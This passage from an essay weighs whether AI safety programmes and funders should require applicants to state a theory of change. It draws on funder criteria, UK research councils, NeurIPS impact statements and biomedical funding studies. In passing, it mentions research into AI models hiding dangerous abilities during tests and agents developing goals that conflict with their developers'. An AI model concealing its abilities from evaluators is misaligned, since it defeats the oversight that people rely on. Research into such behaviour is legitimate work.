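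Linsefors said that people closer to the centre of the community learn how funders evaluate applications and what their tastes and cruxes are. She added that there are adversarial reasons for not publishing this, presumably because applicants would tailor their answers to it. Her own opportunities improved a lot when she moved from Sweden to a shared house in London, where she met the person whose guidance led to a grant. An applicant with an equally good project who stays in Sweden may write a weaker 500-word statement because they lack this knowledge.

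The problem is probably most serious for the researchers PIBBSS wants to attract. An ecologist with an idea about populations of AI agents may not know whether a reviewer needs an explanation of why deceptive AI is dangerous. The reviewer may not know enough ecology to follow the middle of the argument, however well the ecologist writes it.

Giving applicants feedback before judging their applications removes much of this disadvantage. During AI Safety Camp's weeks of comments and calls, an organiser can write "I already accept this part, but who would run the test?", so the applicant doesn't have to guess what is missing. Feedback doesn't help people who were too discouraged to send a draft. It also takes staff time, so a funder with many applications may not be able to offer it.

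Coaching also makes rationalisations harder to catch. An organiser who has spent three weeks helping a lead repair a theory of change may have supplied the best parts of it, and will find it hard to judge impartially. The lead may leave with a good argument that played no part in their choice of project and won't influence how they run it. The camp could reduce this by having one organiser coach and another decide. It could also ask leads to explain the theory of change aloud, without the document, to someone who hasn't read it.

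### Three strengths of the rule

A programme can require a theory of change in three ways. It can ask people to write one down without setting a standard it must meet, which is roughly what PIBBSS did with its reports in 2023. It can ask for a plausible one, whose steps follow from reasonable assumptions that the organiser need not share, as AI Safety Camp does. Or it can ask for one that convinces the reviewer that the project will reduce risk. The objections apply much more strongly to some of these requirements than to others.

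| Objection | Write one down | Have a plausible one | Convince the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state the value of exploratory research beforehand | Weak: "we don't know yet, but here are three possibilities" is a valid answer | Moderate: depends on whether organisers accept missing links | Strong: the reviewer has little to be convinced by |
| The question leaves out diffuse effects | Weak if the form asks about them | Moderate: organisers can accept them, but vague claims also get through | Strong: nobody can demonstrate the effect |
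| People write the story after choosing the project | Weak: they gain little by inventing one, though perhaps nobody checks it | Strong: a clever applicant can nearly always find something plausible | Moderate to strong: a tough reviewer catches more, but persuasive writers still do well |
| Insiders have an advantage | Weak: no place depends on the answer | Moderate: coaching removes much of it | Strong: it pays to know what the reviewer believes |

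Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives another reason to be wary of requiring applicants to convince the reviewer. It calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may well deploy it despite a problem that is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Dai therefore thinks work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, since solving them brings AGI closer while the obscure problems remain.

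Reviewers at a safety programme can presumably see many problems that a chief executive can't. But they will have blind spots of their own, and a project aimed at one of these will fail to convince them. Under AI Safety Camp's rule, such a project still has a chance.

Whether the camp's plan to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously for its 2027 edition helps therefore depends on how organisers carry it out. They will catch more rationalisations and keep the variety of projects if they press leads on whether each step follows and what evidence would prove an assumption wrong. But if they start rejecting assumptions because they disagree with them, leads will in practice have to convince the reviewer.

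## What similar requirements elsewhere have done

### What AI safety funders ask

AI safety funders usually ask some version of AI Safety Camp's question, but most count a good answer in the applicant's favour without requiring one for funding.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is the most explicit about theories of change. Its *Our grantmaking process* says the fund is "most excited about" people and projects with a clear theory of change, meaning a concrete vision of how the work can contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI or otherwise reduce the risk. The fund will still support work it thinks is sufficiently positive "even if the case for impact is more vague". One grantmaker investigates each application and scores it from -5 to +5, then others add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Because each score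 covers the whole application, a strong track record can presumably make up for a weak theory of change.

Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, lists theory of change first among its criteria for AI governance grants. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, asks whether a project has "a plausible strategy" for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether the theory of change justifies the activities the grant would fund. AI Safety Camp's question doesn't cover the second point, which would catch an applicant who argues convincingly that lawmakers need better evidence and then requests money for a podcast aimed at students.

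Coefficient Giving weighs its criteria "holistically", so it doesn't formally require any single answer. But theory of change is one of three criteria that dominate the first stage, a form that should take about an hour. Most applicants get no feedback on the form, so they have to guess what the reader already believes, which is the problem Linsefors described. Applicants who reach a grant investigation can revise their proposal in conversation with the investigator.

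For research projects, the same call suggests a less demanding test, which is whether at least one of the more likely results would change policy or strategy in a specific way. Researchers who don't know what they will find can still answer this by listing the likely findings and saying what somebody would do differently after each.

Open Philanthropy wrote most of the theory of change itself when it called for technical research in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), with about $40 million to spend, listed 21 research areas and explained two worries behind them: that AI agents of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and that today's safety techniques will stop working once AI far surpasses people. Applicants first submitted only 300 words, though the funder warned that it "may ask" them to connect their proposal to these worries. An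 applicant who wanted to study whether models can hide dangerous abilities during tests, for example, didn't have to explain from scratch why that matters.

This helps outsiders but also ties them to the funder's assumptions. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It had a separate call for projects that train people or bring them together, where the effects are mostly diffuse, and that call listed no theory-of-change criterion.

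The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the process most like AI Safety Camp's. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund, with a coalition of companies, charities and public bodies. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria. The fourth is whether a proposal is actionable, and under it applicants "should outline pathways for impact", including how they will share their findings or see them applied. This is stronger than the ARM Fund's preference, but an applicant could meet it with a plan to publish and present the results, which is only the first step in a theory of change.

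The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that shortlisted applicants worked with its staff to sharpen their theory of change, plan and budget before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and that 60 received funding. Under the guidance, each applicant had four weeks with an assigned adviser, and a panel independent of the advisers judged the result. This separation guards against organisers becoming attached to arguments they helped to write. The institute has not said how many applicants changed their research during those weeks and how many changed only their description of it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

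The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to fund AI Safety Camp, had a broader application form. In 2023 it asked applicants what impact their project would have "on the world", what its goal was, how they would know whether they had achieved it, and what "the path to impact" was. The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026) explains that the managers think their other work is more valuable, and he does not criticize the form.

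Two replacements for the old fund have moved away from asking for a theory of change. Lowe Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, promises early-stage money that is fast and "tolerant of failure". Neither that announcement nor the fund's own page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, lists a theory of change as a criterion. The page gives the typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000. Much of the old fund's remaining money will go through a new platform on which independent evaluators rank applications and donors choose whose rankings to follow. The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The application's four required sections cover what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Applicants can include a theory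 of change, and evaluators can look for one, but neither is required.

Habryka also lets evaluators work without a set rubric. Some people in the field complain that the big AI safety funders, unlike many American foundations and public agencies, all lack a written scheme that awards a fixed number of points for each criterion. The complaint is partly fair, because a Coefficient Giving applicant knows that theory of change matters but can't tell whether it counts for a tenth of the decision or half. But a rubric works best when it rewards things people can measure, such as how many homeless clients a charity has housed. If a funder allotted ten points to theory of change, the reviewer would still have to judge whether an application deserved three or eight.

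### Does a statement change the work?

One applicant's account suggests that asking about a project's impact on the world can tempt people to exaggerate. In *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023), Elizabeth Van Nostrand describes applying for a grant to test vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional problems. She thought it was a good project, but next to that question it felt "small and sad". She felt an urge to make things up and to express far more certainty than she had.

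The form also nearly changed one of her projects. While applying to review the research on stimulants, Van Nostrand found herself adding a plan to develop a protocol for people to test medication on themselves. She didn't want to develop the protocol, and removed it before submitting. She blamed this mostly on the form's questions about how the project could expand. A requirement can evidently influence what people propose, though here it pushed towards a bigger project rather than a more useful one.

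She suggested that funders ask what the applicant's goal is and how they will know they have reached it, and drop the words "on the world". Funders could also publish a list of accepted intermediate goals, such as making safety researchers more productive, so that applicants only need to argue that their project would lead to one of them. A former grantmaker at a large American foundation replied that impact questions select for people who are good at bullshitting. Van Nostrand is now one of the evaluators on Habryka's platform.

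Similar requirements have a longer record outside AI safety. From 2009, Britain's research councils required most grant applicants to write a statement called "Pathways to Impact", after years of government pressure to show what public spending on research achieved. Applicants had up to two pages to explain who might benefit from the research and what they would do to help that happen. The councils said they didn't expect anyone to predict the impact itself. An application needed an acceptable statement to be funded, but the councils ranked applications primarily on scientific quality, so the statement seldom decided who won.

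UK Research and Innovation, which now oversees the councils, dropped the separate statement in March 2020. It said the change would cut bureaucracy and argued that researchers should consider impact throughout their application rather than in a separate document. The councils did not announce that the statements had failed. UK Research and Innovation also backs the Alignment Project, whose term "pathways for impact" closely resembles the statement's old name.

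Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about fifty senior researchers for *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017). The researchers worked at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, where funders asked applicants for statements of expected impact. Many admitted to embellishing these statements or described doing so as normal. They tended to blame competition for money, saying that an honest applicant looks weak if everyone else promises a cure or an economic benefit.

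This is good evidence that established scientists who aren't otherwise dishonest sometimes exaggerate. The sample is too small and too particular to show how common this is, and the interviews can't show how many people improved a project while writing the statement. The finding probably applies best to funders such as Coefficient Giving, where strangers compete on a short form. An applicant to AI Safety Camp has weeks of discussion with an organiser, who can ask what supports a grand claim. But Britain's councils got inflated answers even though they asked a fairly modest question and gave the answer little weight. The camp gives the answer more weight, so its applicants have more to gain from inflating it.

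In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible harms. Authors could write that this didn't apply to them, and the organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. The next year they replaced the requirement with a checklist.

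*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 of the statements. The statements covered many kinds of consequence, from privacy and bias to jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were about what would happen and to whom. *AI Ethics Statements* (Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers. It also found that engagement was very uneven and that authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms, and it concluded that conferences need to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance.

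Neither NeurIPS study could have found much effect on the research, because the authors wrote their statements after finishing the work. At best, a statement could influence their next project. AI Safety Camp asks for a theory of change before a team exists, when the project lead can still change the research question. The NeurIPS studies are better evidence of how well people answer when nothing depends on the answer and nobody replies to it. That is close to the weakest form of the rule, where a programme only asks people to write something down.

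*Ethics and Society Review* (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme at Stanford University that did both things NeurIPS left out. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to write about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes, and the university didn't release the money until the process was complete. The panel handled 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project.

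This is the best evidence that a required statement can change the work, but the people who ran the scheme also ran the survey, and researchers may be inclined to tell those who control their grants that the process was useful. The scheme also asked about harms, which an outsider can often point out, whereas a theory of change is about benefits that may depend on technical details. Still, the difference between Stanford and NeurIPS, like the anecdotes from AI safety, suggests that a statement matters most when somebody reads it early and responds.

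### The research plan at MATS

MATS, an AI safety research fellowship much larger than PIBBSS, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Like PIBBSS, it asks for a theory of change after admitting people. Fellows write a research plan, and in a guide to the plan MATS asks them to think about their project's theory of change and its threat model, meaning their account of how AI could cause the harm.

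The plan alone has little effect on whether a fellow gets an extension. According to the guide, that decision rests mainly on the mentor's assessment, and fellows may depart somewhat from what they wrote. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, an extension lasts 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of the fellows who applied in recent cohorts got one. A fellow with a supportive mentor therefore has little reason to exaggerate in the plan. Thinking through the plan may also be useful, since fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for later work needed much of the same material.

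MATS grades these plans, so it can check whether the grades are informative. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (MATS, 2026) examines this as part of a review of how the programme selected its summer 2026 cohort from about 2,200 applicants. It raises the possibility that the grading is "essentially noise", in which case the programme should reconsider whether grading is worthwhile.

Grades for theories of change could predict good research even if writing them didn't improve it, because strong researchers may write better plans. To measure the effect of the requirement, a programme would have to compare people who wrote a theory of change with similar people who didn't, and have judges rate their projects without knowing who had written one. No AI safety programme seems to have published such a comparison. MATS is large enough to try one, and with 60 fellows in each group it could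 detect a big effect, but probably not the smaller improvement that would be enough to justify a few hours of writing.

### Does asking for foreseeable results cost discoveries?

*Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), is the study people cite most often here. It compares two ways of funding biologists, and follows 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funds people rather than projects: it appoints investigators for five years, is fairly forgiving at the first renewal, and lets them change direction without asking. Most American biologists depend instead on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically run for three to five years and require a detailed project with specific aims and some preliminary results.

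HHMI chooses outstanding people, who would have done well anyway, so Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the investigators, then measured how each group's output changed over time.

The HHMI programme is estimated to have raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. Their research also moved further from their earlier topics, which suggests that they used their freedom to explore.

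The number of flops rose roughly in line with total output, which grew 39%, while the number of top papers rose much faster. By this rough calculation, a paper from an HHMI investigator was about as likely to flop as before and around 40% more likely to be a hit. Freedom did not bring a much higher failure rate, at least among published papers, but the figures leave out lines of work that the scientists abandoned without publishing.

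This gives some support to people who object to requiring a theory of change, but the study didn't test that requirement. HHMI investigators also had more money, time and prestige, and a different kind of review, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A theory of change also differs from a list of specific aims. NIH applicants commit to particular experiments, whereas an AI Safety Camp lead says what would follow if the project succeeded, and could keep that goal while changing every experiment.

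The HHMI scientists also differed from most people in AI safety programmes because they had already shown excellent judgement about what to work on when HHMI gave them freedom. A newcomer with three months and no track record may use the same freedom to pick a fashionable problem. Senior fellows at PIBBSS are more like the HHMI scientists, which is a reason to apply the requirement less strictly to them than to first-time project leads.

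Citations are a poor measure of success in AI safety as well. A biology paper that thousands of others build on has probably been useful to somebody, but an AI paper can become just as influential by making models more capable, and a safety programme might regret having supported it.

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, 2017) deals more directly with whether people can foresee the uses of research. It linked NIH grants over 27 years to later patents. About 10% of grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Basic and applied research were about equally likely to produce such a paper. A reviewer who favoured grants with an obvious practical purpose would therefore have gained little by this measure, and would have rejected a lot of work that inventors later drew on.

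Biomedicine has thousands of companies searching the literature for anything they can turn into a product, so someone who needs a finding has a good chance of coming across it even if the paper states no use. Far fewer people search AI safety research this way. A result about how models represent their goals may reach a handful of busy teams at AI companies, who may have only a few months to use it before the next model makes it out of date. AI safety researchers therefore have more reason to work out beforehand who would use a result, even if they often guess wrong.
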